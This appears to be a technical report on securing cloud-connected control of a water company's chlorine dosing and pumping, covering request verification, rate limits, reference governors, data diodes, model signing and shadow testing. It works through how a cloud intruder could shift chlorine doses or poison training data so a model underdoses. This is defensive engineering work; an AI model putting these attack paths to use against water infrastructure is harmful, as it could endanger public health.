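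Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built the whole process on one industrial PC. The system checks the sender and whether the request is complete, translates the request into parameters, queues it, waits until the plant is ready and then checks the new values. In a laboratory, it carried out a valid request to run a stirrer at 700 revolutions per minute. It also handled seven faulty cases correctly, including an unknown sender, the absence of a person the rules required to be present, and a value outside the permitted range.

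The cloud connection was not ready, so operators entered the requests by hand. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not how well the system would withstand a determined intruder. Zhao and colleagues say that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178, although ABB and Emerson have proprietary products. In December 2025, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International was still recruiting members for a new working group on the subject (*Call for Experts*, 2025). Verification of request is therefore carefully designed, but there is little experience of using it in operation.

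Zhao and colleagues also criticise an earlier design that ran the checks in Microsoft's Azure cloud, because this exposes the checks to a wider network. If the same cloud sends the targets and checks them, an intruder who controls it can change both the targets and the checks.

### The local check, step by step

NE 178 suits occasional requests. For programs that write setpoints continuously, NAMUR has a separate recommendation, NE 194, which adds limits on the rate of change, a watchdog that detects when the outside program stops responding, and rules for what happens then. The water company could combine the two recommendations.

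Chlorine dosing is a harder test of such a check than pumping, because a wrong dose can harm people. Suppose the cloud proposes a new chlorine dose every five minutes. The works permits 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/l) and a change of at most 0.05 mg/l per five minutes. The current dose is 0.8. (These figures are invented.)

1. **Authenticate.** The works checks who sent the target and whether that sender may change the chlorine dose. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that logs give an AI system an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can later trace its decisions. This step stops strangers, but not an intruder who has taken over the real cloud account.
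2. **Test the range.** A target of 1.2 mg/l passes and 2.0 fails.
3. **Test the rate of change.** A target of 0.85 passes and 0.95 fails. The works has to compare the target with the dose now in force, because an intruder could otherwise send a series of refused targets, each close to the last, until a high one passed. It also has to limit the change per five minutes and not per message, or fourteen quick messages could raise the dose to 1.5 within seconds.
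4. **Test the age.** Each target carries a creation time, an expiry time and a serial number, so the works can refuse old or repeated messages. The works needs a clock that the cloud cannot set.
5. **Test against the current state of the plant.** The works might refuse to lower the dose while its own analyser shows too little chlorine in the treated water. The readings must come directly from the plant and not through the cloud.
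6. **Accept, clamp or refuse.** To clamp a target is to replace it with the nearest permitted value, so a request for 0.95 becomes 0.85.
7. **Time out.** If no valid target arrives for ten minutes, the works moves to a local default of 1.0 mg/l.

Designers can easily put the age test too early. The works has to test a request's age again immediately before acting on it, because the request may have been waiting in storage. Zhao and colleagues store waiting requests so that they survive a power cut. Without an expiry time, a request from before the cut could take effect hours later, when conditions have changed. In their published example, the request was created 13 minutes before the system received it, and none of their four sample rules for a request's contents covers age. That delay is harmless for a laboratory stirrer but would be too long for a five-minute chlorine target.

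Requests for relative changes are also risky. Zhao and colleagues' system can accept a change such as "30%" and calculate the new value from the current one. Carrying out the same 30% increase twice would raise the value by 69% in total, whereas repeating a request for a fixed dose of 0.85 mg/l would leave the dose at 0.85 mg/l.

*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) gives a simple example of checking a request against the plant's state. An outside program asks to shut the inlet valve of a water tank. The system refuses if the level is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum, since the tank might not refill for a long time. If the system accepts, it also closes the outlet valve, because the tank would otherwise keep draining after the request had passed the check.

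Whether to clamp or refuse a request depends on whether its settings need to change together. Clamping works well for a single dose, because 0.85 is a small step towards the requested 0.95. But if a request raises the feed of two ingredients by the same proportion and the system clamps only one, the mixture will be wrong even though each feed is within its limits. NE 178 avoids this by requiring the plant to carry out all the changes in a request or none.

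### How far an intruder could move the chlorine dose

An intruder who controls the cloud can send targets that pass every test of identity, range, rate and age. In steps of 0.05 mg/l every five minutes, the intruder can raise the dose from 0.8 to 1.5 mg/l in 70 minutes (14 steps) or lower it from 0.8 to 0.5 mg/l in 30 minutes (6 steps).

Lowering the dose is probably more dangerous than raising it, because too little chlorine lets microbes survive. The company could let the cloud raise the dose by up to 0.05 every five minutes but lower it by only 0.01, so an intruder would need 150 minutes to reach the lower limit. The works should be free to return to the local default of 1.0 faster than the cloud could, because recovering from 0.5 at 0.05 per five minutes would take 50 minutes.

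A rate limit gives people time to stop an attack, but it only helps if they notice the attack and can respond. Suppose an intruder changes the dose targets at all 40 works at once, and a control-room operator needs five minutes to check each works and switch it to local control. By the time the dose reaches 1.5 everywhere else, the operator has reached 14 works. If the dose is falling at 0.05 per step, the operator has reached six by the time the others get to 0.5. The company therefore needs one switch that rejects cloud targets at every works. The switch must not depend on the same cloud, and it should only be able to turn cloud control off.

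### What the limits do not stop

**Harmful combinations.** Engineers often judge disinfection by multiplying the chlorine concentration by the time the water spends in contact with it. Suppose a contact tank holds 600 cubic metres and the product must be at least 15. For simplicity, the table does not account for the chlorine that the water uses up.

| Dose | Flow | Contact time | Product | Enough? |
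|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 mg/l | 10 m³ per minute | 60 min | 48 | Yes |
| 0.5 mg/l | 10 m³ per minute | 60 min | 30 | Yes |
| 0.8 mg/l | 30 m³ per minute | 20 min | 16 | Yes |
| 0.5 mg/l | 30 m³ per minute | 20 min | 10 | No |

The low dose is safe at the usual flow, and the high flow is safe at the usual dose, but together they leave the water poorly disinfected. An intruder could produce this combination by sending a permitted chlorine dose and a permitted pumping schedule. The company can add a rule about the product, but only if someone thinks of it. Luo and colleagues' program chose 12 settings at a time, which gives 66 possible pairs and 220 groups of three.

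**Repeated swings.** At the permitted rate, the dose can go from 0.5 to 1.5 and back in 200 minutes, about seven times a day. Each step passes the check, but the equipment wears faster and customers get water that keeps changing. The company could also limit the total movement per day. But if that limit counts every movement, an intruder can use it up and leave the dose stuck at 0.5. The limit should therefore count only movements away from the local default, so that the dose can always return to it.

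No works has data on what the other 39 are doing. If the cloud starts a 500-kilowatt pump at all 40 in the same minute, the company's demand jumps by 20 megawatts, even though every works stays within its limits. The effect is much larger in an electricity fleet, where 100,000 home batteries switching from idle to charging at 5 kilowatts each would raise demand by 500 megawatts.

Target expiry can cause the same problem without an intruder. Suppose 100,000 solar systems are each exporting 5 kilowatts under a flexible limit, and their default limit is 1 kilowatt. If the cloud service fails and all their targets expire together, the grid loses 400 megawatts at once. To prevent this, each device can wait a random time before reducing its output, or reduce it gradually. Spread over ten minutes, the loss is 40 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid operator time to start other plants. But a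 random delay is unsuitable for an emergency signal that every device must obey immediately.

### Whether limits can be safe for every permitted sequence

The disagreement about cloud targets is over whether engineers can write limits that keep the process safe under every sequence of targets the limits allow. If they can, an intruder in the cloud can waste money and energy but can't cause a dangerous condition at the site. Otherwise, the limits only slow the intruder down, and safety depends on somebody noticing the intrusion in time.

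Control theory offers a method for writing such limits. A reference governor is a program that sits between whoever sends the targets and the controller that follows them. Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, describe its simplest form with a rule equivalent to

new target = last target + κ × (requested target − last target)

At each step, the governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which a model predicts that the process, starting from its current state, will stay within its limits. A κ of 1 accepts the requested target, 0 keeps the last target, and a value in between moves the target only part of the way toward the request.

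The governor approves a target only if the process would stay within its limits with that target held forever. It can therefore always fall back on the last approved target at the next step. If the process starts with a safe target, it stays within its limits at every later step, whatever anyone requests. This guarantee covers harmful combinations and swings as well as single bad values, provided that the limits describe the harm. A governor whose limits include the required product of concentration and contact time would refuse the last row of the table.

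The proof depends on the model being correct. Garone and Kolmanovsky note that a sudden disturbance, such as a burst of dirty water at a treatment works, can make the last approved target unsafe. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) extends the guarantee to cases where the governor has only an estimate of the process's state, as long as the error stays within known bounds. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) points out that the classical guarantee no longer holds when the prediction model changes during operation. A company that retrains the controller underneath the governor should therefore recalculate the safe targets.

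Luo and colleagues' experience in real buildings is less encouraging. They had to write 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other readings. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but found it very hard to list them all in advance. The limits sometimes contradicted each other and left no permitted action, and some were so tight that Trane's ordinary controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the program would stay within the limits on actions, but considered it impossible to guarantee this for the limits on future readings. They also had no accurate simulator of the plant.

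These findings are consistent with the theory, because the proof depends on a complete list of limits and a correct model, and Luo and colleagues had neither. They could tolerate these gaps because a slightly warm building is uncomfortable but seldom dangerous. Where the list is incomplete and the harm is serious, the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC to limit AI control without a human in the loop is more convincing.

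### Where such limits are plausible

Engineers can write nearly complete limits for the water company's pumping schedule. Suppose a reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres, customers never use more than 600 an hour, and the pumps can deliver 900. The local controller follows the cloud's schedule while the reservoir is between 40% and 95% full. At 40% it starts the pumps regardless of the schedule, and at 95% it stops them.

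Once the pumps start, the reservoir gains at least 300 cubic metres an hour, so no sequence of schedules can take it much below 40%. If the power fails at that level, the remaining 2,400 cubic metres last at least four hours. The engineers need only the pump capacity, the highest demand and a reliable level gauge to show this. They should also set a minimum running time, so the cloud can't wear out the pumps by constantly switching them, and stagger the starts across the 40 works.

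Other processes are less straightforward:

| Process | Are complete limits plausible? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a reservoir | Yes | One slow, measurable level and a simple local override |
| Charging a battery | Yes for the battery, no for the grid | Local protection sees the battery's charge and temperature but not the rest of the fleet |
| Cooling a building or data centre | Mostly | On-site rules can usually take over before temperatures become harmful |
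| Dosing chlorine | Only with reliable local measurement | The safe dose changes with the flow and the quality of the water |
| Running a chemical reactor that can overheat by itself | Seldom | Some permitted steps may be impossible to reverse in time |

The speed of a process does not determine whether local limits are likely to work. Chlorine dosing is slow, but its safe range changes with the quality of the raw water, and staff may not learn that microbes have survived until a laboratory test comes back.

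The water company has good reason to accept the pumping schedule from the cloud, but much less reason to accept chlorine doses that way, since the learned controller already runs well on site and uses the cloud only for model updates. If the company still wants central advice on chlorine, the cloud can send suggestions for an operator to approve. One suggestion a day for each works makes 40 decisions a day, few enough for a person to examine properly.

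## Sending site data to the cloud without opening a way back

The cloud needs readings from the works to calculate a pumping schedule or train a chlorine model. But most connections that carry readings out can also carry commands in. As an invented example, suppose each of the 40 works exports 200 readings a minute at 16 bytes each. Each works then sends 4.6 megabytes a day, about as much as one phone photograph, and a delay of a few minutes does no harm. Almost any link is fast enough, so the company can choose one for its security.

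The table lists five ways to send the readings, ordered from least to most assurance. The buffer zone, which engineers often call a DMZ, is a small separate network between the plant and everything outside it.

| Way of sending data | What can still come back in | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule that lets the cloud fetch readings | Any command that the open port accepts | Correct rules and a sound firewall |
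| Connection opened only from inside | Replies, which may contain commands | What the program at the works does with replies |
| Copy of the plant database in a buffer zone | Nothing directly from the cloud, but possibly traffic from the copy's computer | The link between the copy and the plant |
| Brokered connection | Whatever the broker passes on | The broker's checks, and nobody taking it over |
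| Data diode | Nothing through the diode | Hardware and cabling |

### Why "outbound only" is usually two-way

If the cloud fetches the readings itself, the company has to open a numbered port in its firewall to let in that kind of traffic. Industrial protocols such as Modbus use the same port for reading and writing, so a firewall rule meant to let the cloud read a pressure may also let it change a setpoint. Some firewalls can inspect each message and block write commands, but NCSC points out that they must decrypt encrypted traffic to do this, which makes them valuable targets.

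The UK-led connectivity principles announced by ASD's ACSC (2026) recommend starting every connection from inside the site. The site then needs no port open to incoming connections, but replies can still carry commands. Even an upload needs replies under TCP, the protocol beneath most internet traffic, because the two computers exchange messages to set up the connection and the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives. Most firewalls track connections opened from inside and let the replies through without a separate rule. They check that a reply belongs to an open connection, but may not inspect any commands it contains.

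Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that relies on this. AWS's *Amazon IoT secure tunneling* describes two-way access to devices behind firewalls, and it works roughly like this:

1. A program on the device opens an encrypted connection to AWS. According to AWS's *What is secure tunneling?*, it typically uses port 443, the port for ordinary secure web pages.
2. An engineer somewhere else connects a laptop to AWS.
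3. AWS joins the two connections, and the engineer's commands reach the device as incoming data on a connection that the device opened.

In 2020 AWS began letting customers change a device's parameters through a web page while running commands on the same device (AWS, 2020). Customers don't need to send a technician, and AWS authenticates and encrypts the tunnels. AWS also tells customers that they can keep their inbound firewall rules and the level of security those rules provide. This is accurate about the rules, but the service adds a write path into the site that does not appear in them.

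An export program that accepts only receipts still has to read them, and a flaw in the code that reads them could let an intruder in. The company could instead use UDP, a simpler protocol that sends data without waiting for an answer, and block all traffic in the other direction. NCSC describes this as the simplest form of one-way flow. The flow stays one-way only until somebody changes the network rules by mistake or an intruder changes them on purpose.

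### Copies and brokers

NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian database to a second one in the buffer zone, using a one-way transfer. Outside programs then query the copy, not the original. An intruder who takes over the copy can read and falsify it, but can reach the plant only if the link between the two databases also carries traffic toward the plant, as an ordinary TCP connection does.

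A broker also checks the content of messages. NRC's *Secure Network Design*, which Sandia National Laboratories prepared in 2012, describes a gateway that keeps separate connections to the two networks. A program on the gateway checks whether each message is appropriate and properly formed. The messages passing through should not be able to change the gateway's settings.

At the water company, the broker could accept only a serial number with the word "received" as a reply, and reject anything longer. NCSC also advises checking for hidden content, because a harmless-looking text field may contain encoded data. An intruder who takes over the broker can bypass these checks, so NCSC wants operators to actively update the broker and protect it with modern authentication.

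### How a data diode works

A normal fibre-optic link has one fibre for each direction. In a data diode, the sending side has a light transmitter and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so nothing can travel back. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 in parts, using an optical splitter and two boxes that convert network signals to light. The sending box would not work without incoming light, so the splitter fed some of its own light back to it. They taped over the unused transmitter on the receiving box.

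Ordinary network software fails on such a link for several reasons. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, ran into them one after another:

- With no light coming back, the computer reported the link as disconnected. Scott added a third converter just to supply light.
- The sender could not look up the receiver's hardware address, because a lookup needs an answer. The address had to go in by hand.
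- The file transfer program sent a packet, waited for an acknowledgement and gave up. Scott wrote a replacement that waits 10 milliseconds and then sends the next packet regardless.

Industrial protocols have the same problem. *How to Access Process Data Through a Data Diode*, a guide from the supplier Cogent DataHub, gives the examples of OPC UA and MQTT, two common ways of sharing plant data. One version of OPC UA can send data over UDP without needing replies, but it does not guarantee delivery.

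Commercial diodes usually hide the problem with a proxy, a stand-in computer, on each side. EPRI's *Cyber Security Isolation for Maintenance, Monitoring, and Diagnostic Applications* (2016), from the US power industry's research institute, explains that these proxies simulate the missing acknowledgements. The proxy at the plant answers the database as if it were the destination, then sends the data through the diode. The proxy on the far side opens a new connection to the real destination. Because the plant proxy cannot confirm that the data arrived, the database's log may record readings as delivered when they never reached the cloud.

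Sources differ on how much maintenance a diode needs. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes patching as seldom necessary, while Scott warns that most commercial products rely on Linux servers that need updates. The 2021 paper's view fits the optical hardware, but the proxies do need updates. An intruder on the outer proxy could falsify the exported data but could not send anything back through the diode.

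### Making up for lost packets

Story and den Besten tested how reliably software can send data through their diode by sending a 125-megabyte file 10,000 times in each configuration. With netcat, a basic and widely available tool, only 93.89% of the transfers succeeded, even though the computers were directly connected. In a detailed test on Linux, 99.99% of the packet losses happened because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its memory buffer overflowed.

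The simplest remedy is to send everything twice. If a link loses one packet in a thousand at random, it loses both copies of a packet only once in a million. But the losses in these tests came in clusters, so a copy sent straight after the original would often be lost too. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, therefore sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block. At full speed on Linux, 99.62% of transfers succeeded without the repeat and all 10,000 succeeded with it, though the average time rose from 1.21 to 2.35 seconds. One trial with a simpler program lost 109 packets close together, and a cluster that large could include both copies of a packet even with pydiode's spacing.

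An error-correcting code needs less extra data. Suppose the works sends the numbers 5, 9 and 2, followed by their total, 16. If the 9 is lost, the receiver can recover it by subtracting 5 and 2 from 16. Real codes can replace many lost packets in this way. Lidi, an open-source program that uses such a code, succeeded in 99.29% of transfers with 2% extra data. With 50% extra data, it succeeded every time and took 1.61 seconds.

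Sending data more slowly does not always make transfers more reliable. One simple receiver succeeded in 99.61% of transfers at full speed but in only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second. The company should therefore test the link on the machines it will use. Even with no failures in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Buyers cannot easily compare these results with commercial products because the manufacturers do not publish reliability data.

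The water company can send the same data repeatedly with little delay, because at pydiode's speed a day's readings from one works would cross the diode in less than a tenth of a second.

### What the works gives up

**Confirmation of delivery.** If each message has a serial number, the cloud can detect a gap, but it cannot request the missing messages from the works. According to the Cogent DataHub manual, a user has to move the starting point back by hand and resend the data, which duplicates some of it. Each works sends so little data that it could instead resend the past week's every night and let the cloud discard the duplicates. The cloud also needs an alarm for when data stops arriving, because lidi's receiver kept waiting when a transfer failed in Story and den Besten's tests.

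A remote engineer can see from the exported readings that a dosing pump is failing, but cannot log in through the data diode to adjust it. Someone has to drive to the site, or staff there have to switch on a separate brokered connection for the job.

Computers usually set their clocks by contacting a time server. Without a reply, a clock that runs fast or slow by 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or about two and a half minutes in 90 days. That is half the interval between chlorine decisions, enough to pair a dose with the wrong reading in the training data. A satellite receiver at the works can supply the time, but its radio signal is also an input from outside.

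A certificate is a digital document that proves a computer's identity until an expiry date. Renewing one, or checking whether its issuer has cancelled it, normally requires a reply from outside, which a one-way link blocks. The works therefore needs its own certificate server, or a technician who brings in new certificates before the old ones expire. If neither happens, machines inside the works may stop communicating with each other on the expiry date, even without an attack.

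### A diode guarantees direction and nothing else

The NCSC stresses that a diode only ensures that data flows in one direction. It doesn't check the content, so false readings pass through as easily as true ones. An outward diode doesn't keep plant data confidential either. If an intruder has already entered the plant with an infected laptop, the diode gives them a fast route for sending that data out.

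Some designers add a second diode facing inward so that the cloud can send data back. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", a common design to avoid, when software on the trusted side reads the untrusted content and manages the two-way exchange. Each diode still passes data only one way, but together they form an ordinary two-way connection. A malicious message can attack the plant's software much as it could through a firewall. For a controlled two-way exchange, NCSC expects hardware to verify at least the structure of incoming content before any software on the trusted side reads it. Whether the inward devices in China's power networks would satisfy NCSC depends on how much of this checking is done in hardware.

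Data can also return to the plant through people. If an operator sees a low chlorine reading on a cloud dashboard and raises the dose, the cloud has influenced the pump without sending the plant a message. EPRI therefore wants nuclear plants to keep data from the monitoring side out of operating decisions until engineers have evaluated it. The water company could apply a simpler version of this rule by having operators check the works' own analyser before acting on anything the cloud displays.

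### What the readings bring into the next model

The exported readings also become training data, so gaps in them can affect what a model learns. Suppose a works records 1,000 hours of data, including 20 hours of very cloudy water after storms. The link loses 1% of the ordinary hours and half of the cloudy ones. The cloud still receives 98% of the data, but cloudy hours now make up 1% of the examples instead of 2%. This pattern is plausible because packets get lost when the receiver is overloaded, and a works that reports every change and alarm sends the most data during a storm. The company should count missing data separately for each kind of condition. It can also send data at a constant rate, as pydiode does by adding padding and repeats.

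Complete data can mislead too. EPRI lists calibration and testing among the causes of corrupted values. If a technician dips the chlorine analyser into a test solution for ten minutes, the record shows a sudden overdose that never happened, so the export needs a maintenance flag. EPRI also warns that compression usually loses detail and timing. An average of 0.8 mg/l could mean the level was steady or swung between 0.4 and 1.2. Following the advice to export only summaries therefore loses detail, though it also reduces what an attacker can learn from stolen data.

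CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance on AI, warns that attackers can manipulate AI data to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. An invented example shows how this could work at the water company:

1. The water uses up 0.4 mg/l of chlorine, so a dose of 0.9 leaves 0.5, which is the target.
2. An intruder in the cloud adds 0.2 to every stored chlorine reading. The records now show 0.7 after a dose of 0.9.
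3. The next model learns that the water uses up only 0.2. To leave 0.5, it chooses a dose of 0.7.
4. The real water then contains only 0.3.

The dose of 0.7 is within the works' permitted range. The diode has worked perfectly, but the error the model learned still reaches the plant inside an approved model package. The works' own analyser would show the shortfall, unless the intruder had tampered with that too.

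How far the damage spreads depends on where the tampering happens. False readings from one sensor make up only a fortieth of the pooled data, although they could still distort the version adjusted for that works. An intruder in the central store can alter the records of all 40 works. To detect this, each works can calculate a fingerprint of its daily data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and keep it on site. Before training, staff compare the cloud's records with these fingerprints, which they get from the works by another route because an intruder who can rewrite the cloud's records could also rewrite any fingerprints stored beside them. This check catches changes made after the data left the works. It doesn't catch false sensor readings, because they are already in the data when the fingerprint is calculated. To detect those, the company needs independent evidence,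 such as laboratory samples.

CISA's warning about central stores of plant data is a reason to export only the data needed for training. A chlorine model requires doses, flows and water quality, but not network addresses or alarm limits. Alarm limits would show an intruder how far the dose could move before anyone noticed, so they should stay on site.

### A one-way link at every works

The water company should copy each works' historian (its database of plant readings) into a buffer zone over a data diode, a link that physically runs one way, and let the cloud read only the copy. The readings are few and can arrive late, so lost packets and missing delivery confirmations do little harm. Nobody can change a setting and use the data export to write to the site's systems. NCSC says a company may be able to keep a diode link running while it isolates a site, so head office could still monitor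 the works during an attack.

The main objection to data diodes is price. Story and den Besten report that some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, which would mean over $4 million for 40 works at one per works. But OT Security Notes (2026) lists diode speeds of 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second, and each works needs only about 430 bits per second, so a far simpler link would do. EPRI describes a serial cable with no control wires and a single data wire, which runs from the sender's transmit pin to the receiver's receive pin. It provides about as much digital isolation as an optical diode, but less electrical isolation. At 115,200 bits per second, a common serial speed, it could resend a week of readings in under an hour.

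The company would have to write and maintain the software for this link, and inspect the cable regularly in case a technician has connected the missing wires. If it has nobody to do that, it should buy commercial diodes for the largest works first and use brokered connections at the others. Surge protection can send its pressure readings through an analogue current loop, in which the strength of an electric current represents the reading. A plain loop has no return channel for commands.

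The works will still accept pumping schedules and new chlorine models, so data will not flow only outward. The separate data link lets the company tightly restrict those inbound routes. A schedule is a short message in a fixed format, so a broker can check all of it and pass it only to the pumping controller. If schedules, readings and repair sessions all shared one connection, the broker would have to allow almost any traffic.

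## Bringing a new model from the cloud to the site

The water company replaces its chlorine model only every 90 days, so it can test each new model before using it for control. Ali and colleagues class cloud-trained models as safety-relevant software, which needs validation, a way to restore the previous version, and records for auditors. The table lists the release steps in order.

| Step | Choice to make | How it can fail |
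|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and document the model package | What to include besides the weights | Engineers test one file and ship another |
| 2. Sign it | Who holds the keys, and how many signatures to require | A thief with a single key can sign anything |
| 3. Transfer it to a staging machine | Network download or disk | The file reaches the controller before anyone checks it |
| 4. Check signature, version and file format | Which versions and formats to accept | The works accepts an outdated package, or one that runs hidden code |
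| 5. Test on a plant simulator | Which conditions and faults to simulate | The tests cover only ordinary days |
| 6. Run in shadow | How long, and at how many works | Staff take sensible-looking outputs for good control |
| 7. Obtain local approval | Who may refuse | The approver has no information to judge by |
| 8. Switch over | Which hour, and how many works at first | All 40 works change at once |
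| 9. Watch | Which readings trigger a return | Slow harm goes unnoticed |
| 10. Roll back if needed | Previous model or fallback controller | The old version no longer runs, or the version check blocks it |

### Freezing the package

Freezing a package means no longer changing it once the tests are about to begin. If an engineer later corrects even one setting, the package gets a new version number and goes through the tests again.

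The settings need as much care as the weights. If engineers trained the model on flows in cubic metres per hour but one works supplies them in cubic metres per minute, the model receives a sixtieth of the correct number, even though every weight is right. The package should name each input with its unit and plausible range. It should also list the works the model is meant for, the dates of its training data, its test results and the conditions in which it did badly.

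### What a signature proves

To sign a package, the company calculates its fingerprint, the same kind of short code that protects the exported readings. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. Each works holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If an intruder changes even one weight, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

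A fingerprint without a signature detects accidental damage, but an intruder who replaces the file can replace the fingerprint too. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* therefore keeps the two checks separate. NVIDIA's software checks downloaded files automatically, and customers can also verify that NVIDIA published them. Tools for signing models are fairly new. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, presents signing as a way to verify a model's origin and authenticity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that checks whether a model was signed by its claimed signer.

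A signature proves where a package came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model behaves well. A model trained badly or on poisoned data would still have a valid signature. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, plans to add details such as training data sources and model version to the signed record. That would help an investigator trace a fault, but somebody would still have to test the model.

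The water company can require two signatures instead of one. The training team signs the package, and a separate test team signs the test record, which contains the package's fingerprint. An intruder in the training computers could then produce a signed model but not a signed record that it had passed its tests.

### Separate keys, expiry dates and old versions

Old packages keep their valid signatures, so an intruder could deliver last year's model, including a flaw that the company has since corrected. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, calls this a rollback attack in *Security*. It also covers freeze attacks, in which an intruder hides new releases so that a site keeps running an old one.

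The Update Framework (TUF) divides the signing among four roles, as its *Roles and metadata* describes. Each role signs a small file about the packages, and each file has an expiry date.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for every role, and the number of signatures each role needs | A stolen key staying valid after the company replaces it |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each package | Altered packages, and endless downloads that fill the disk |
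| Snapshot | The version numbers of the lists that belong together | Mixtures of files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hiding a new release for long |

A computer normally re-signs the timestamp automatically, so the timestamp key has to be online, where a thief might reach it. But that key cannot be used to approve a model. The company can keep the other keys offline, for example on devices in a safe.

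Requiring several signatures helps too. If each key has, say, a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a role with one key has a 1% chance of compromise. A role that needs any two of three keys has a chance of about 3 × 0.01² = 0.03%. This assumes the thefts are independent, so keeping all three keys in the same safe would provide much less protection. The company can also lose one of the three keys and still sign.

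To block old versions of the list, each site stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. An intruder with a stolen key could exploit this by issuing a list with an enormous version number, which would cause sites to reject every later genuine list. To recover, the company replaces the keys, and each site then discards its stored numbers.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the design, since it addresses a narrow threat. The water company can also spot a freeze by having each works report its model version along with its other data. At a works that receives packages by disk, a one-day timestamp would expire before the technician arrived, so two weeks would be more practical.

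An expiry date should only stop the works from *installing* a package. If an installed model stopped dosing when that date passed, it would have the same weakness as an inverter with a licence switch.

### Uptane's two repositories

Each works has its own version of the chlorine model, so a genuine package can still go to the wrong works. Carmakers have the same problem on a much larger scale. Uptane (2017), a project that adapts TUF to vehicles, argued that earlier update systems made carmakers choose between tailoring updates to each car on demand and staying secure if a key was stolen.

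Uptane uses two repositories, or stores of signed files. People control the image repository, which holds the software and changes rarely, and they sign with offline keys. The director repository is largely automatic. It looks up what each vehicle contains and signs an instruction listing the software to install. The vehicle's main update computer installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same size and fingerprint.

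An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose among genuine files but cannot add a new one. The current Uptane standard narrows that choice with a release counter, which rules out older files, and a hardware identifier, which rules out files made for other equipment. The water company could use the name of each works as the hardware identifier, so that works 3 would reject the model for works 17.

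Small controllers may lack the computing power for all these checks. Uptane allows a secondary computer to check only the director's signed list, while the main computer compares both repositories. The works can divide the job the same way. The staging machine runs the full checks, and the dosing controller checks the signature one last time because somebody could replace the file as it moves between the two machines.

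Uptane does not cover malware inside a trusted package or a break-in at the place where engineers build the software. It is also more complex than the water company needs. The company has 40 works and four releases a year, so an engineer can sign the list of assignments by hand with an offline key instead of using an automatic director.

### File formats that can run code

The site has to check the signature before opening the package, because some model files can run code as soon as a computer loads them. Python's pickle format, long used for saved models, contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Restricted loaders reduce the danger by accepting only a short list of harmless instructions, as long as the loader itself has no flaw.

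A safetensors file contains only blocks of numbers and a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block. It can't carry instructions, so the program that calculates with the numbers must already be at the works. ONNX, another common format, also describes the calculation as a series of standard operations, so the works can run a new network structure without a new program. Some ONNX models need additional custom code, and the works should refuse those.

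Industrial packages often contain more than a model. Siemens describes packing the model and its "business logic", the rules that surround it, into a file that runs offline. The buyer should ask what form those rules take and review any code in the same way as other software.

If the format holds only numbers, the works can check them thoroughly. A network with 12 inputs, one layer of 32 units and a single output has 449 weights, so the works can refuse a file with any other number of them. It can also refuse infinite values. These checks protect the computer from a malformed file, but a file can pass them and still contain bad weights.

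### Testing on a simulator and in shadow

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting tests on equipment built for that purpose, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. More realistic tests follow, including hardware in the loop, which connects a real controller to a simulated plant. The AI system should move to the live plant for further tests only after these stages.

The company can use the simulator to test conditions it cannot safely create at a works. It can replay recorded storms and algal blooms, freeze the chlorine reading at 0.5, or remove the turbidity signal. The simulated water also responds to the model's doses. But if the simulated water uses up less chlorine than real water does, a model that doses too little will pass the tests.

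In shadow running, the new model receives live readings and the works records its proposed doses, while the old model keeps control. This needs no simulator and puts no water at risk, so all 40 works can take part. In 14 days they would produce 161,280 proposed doses. The records show whether the program crashes, how often the proposed doses fall outside the permitted range and where they differ from the old model's. The new model should run on a separate processor so that it cannot slow the old model.

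Shadow running can't show how the model's own actions affect the process. Suppose the old controller halves any chlorine error at each step, while a fault makes the new model change the dose by 2.5 times the error. For simplicity, assume each dose change shifts the chlorine level by the same amount before the next step. All figures are in mg/l, and a positive error means too little chlorine.

| Step | Error in shadow | Dose change the new model proposes | Error with the new model in control | Dose change it makes |
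|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | +0.100 | 0.040 | +0.100 |
| 2 | 0.020 | +0.050 | −0.060 | −0.150 |
| 3 | 0.010 | +0.025 | 0.090 | +0.225 |
| 4 | 0.005 | +0.013 | −0.135 | −0.338 |

In shadow mode, the model's proposals shrink at every step because the old controller is correcting the error, but when the same model is in control, it makes the error grow by half at each step. A limit of 0.05 mg/l per step would stop the growth but leave the dose swinging by 0.05 mg/l indefinitely.

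The simulator should catch this fault, because it closes the loop between dose and chlorine. As an intermediate stage on the real plant, the works can limit the new model's dose to a narrow band around the old model's, such as 0.02 mg/l either way, while somebody watches.

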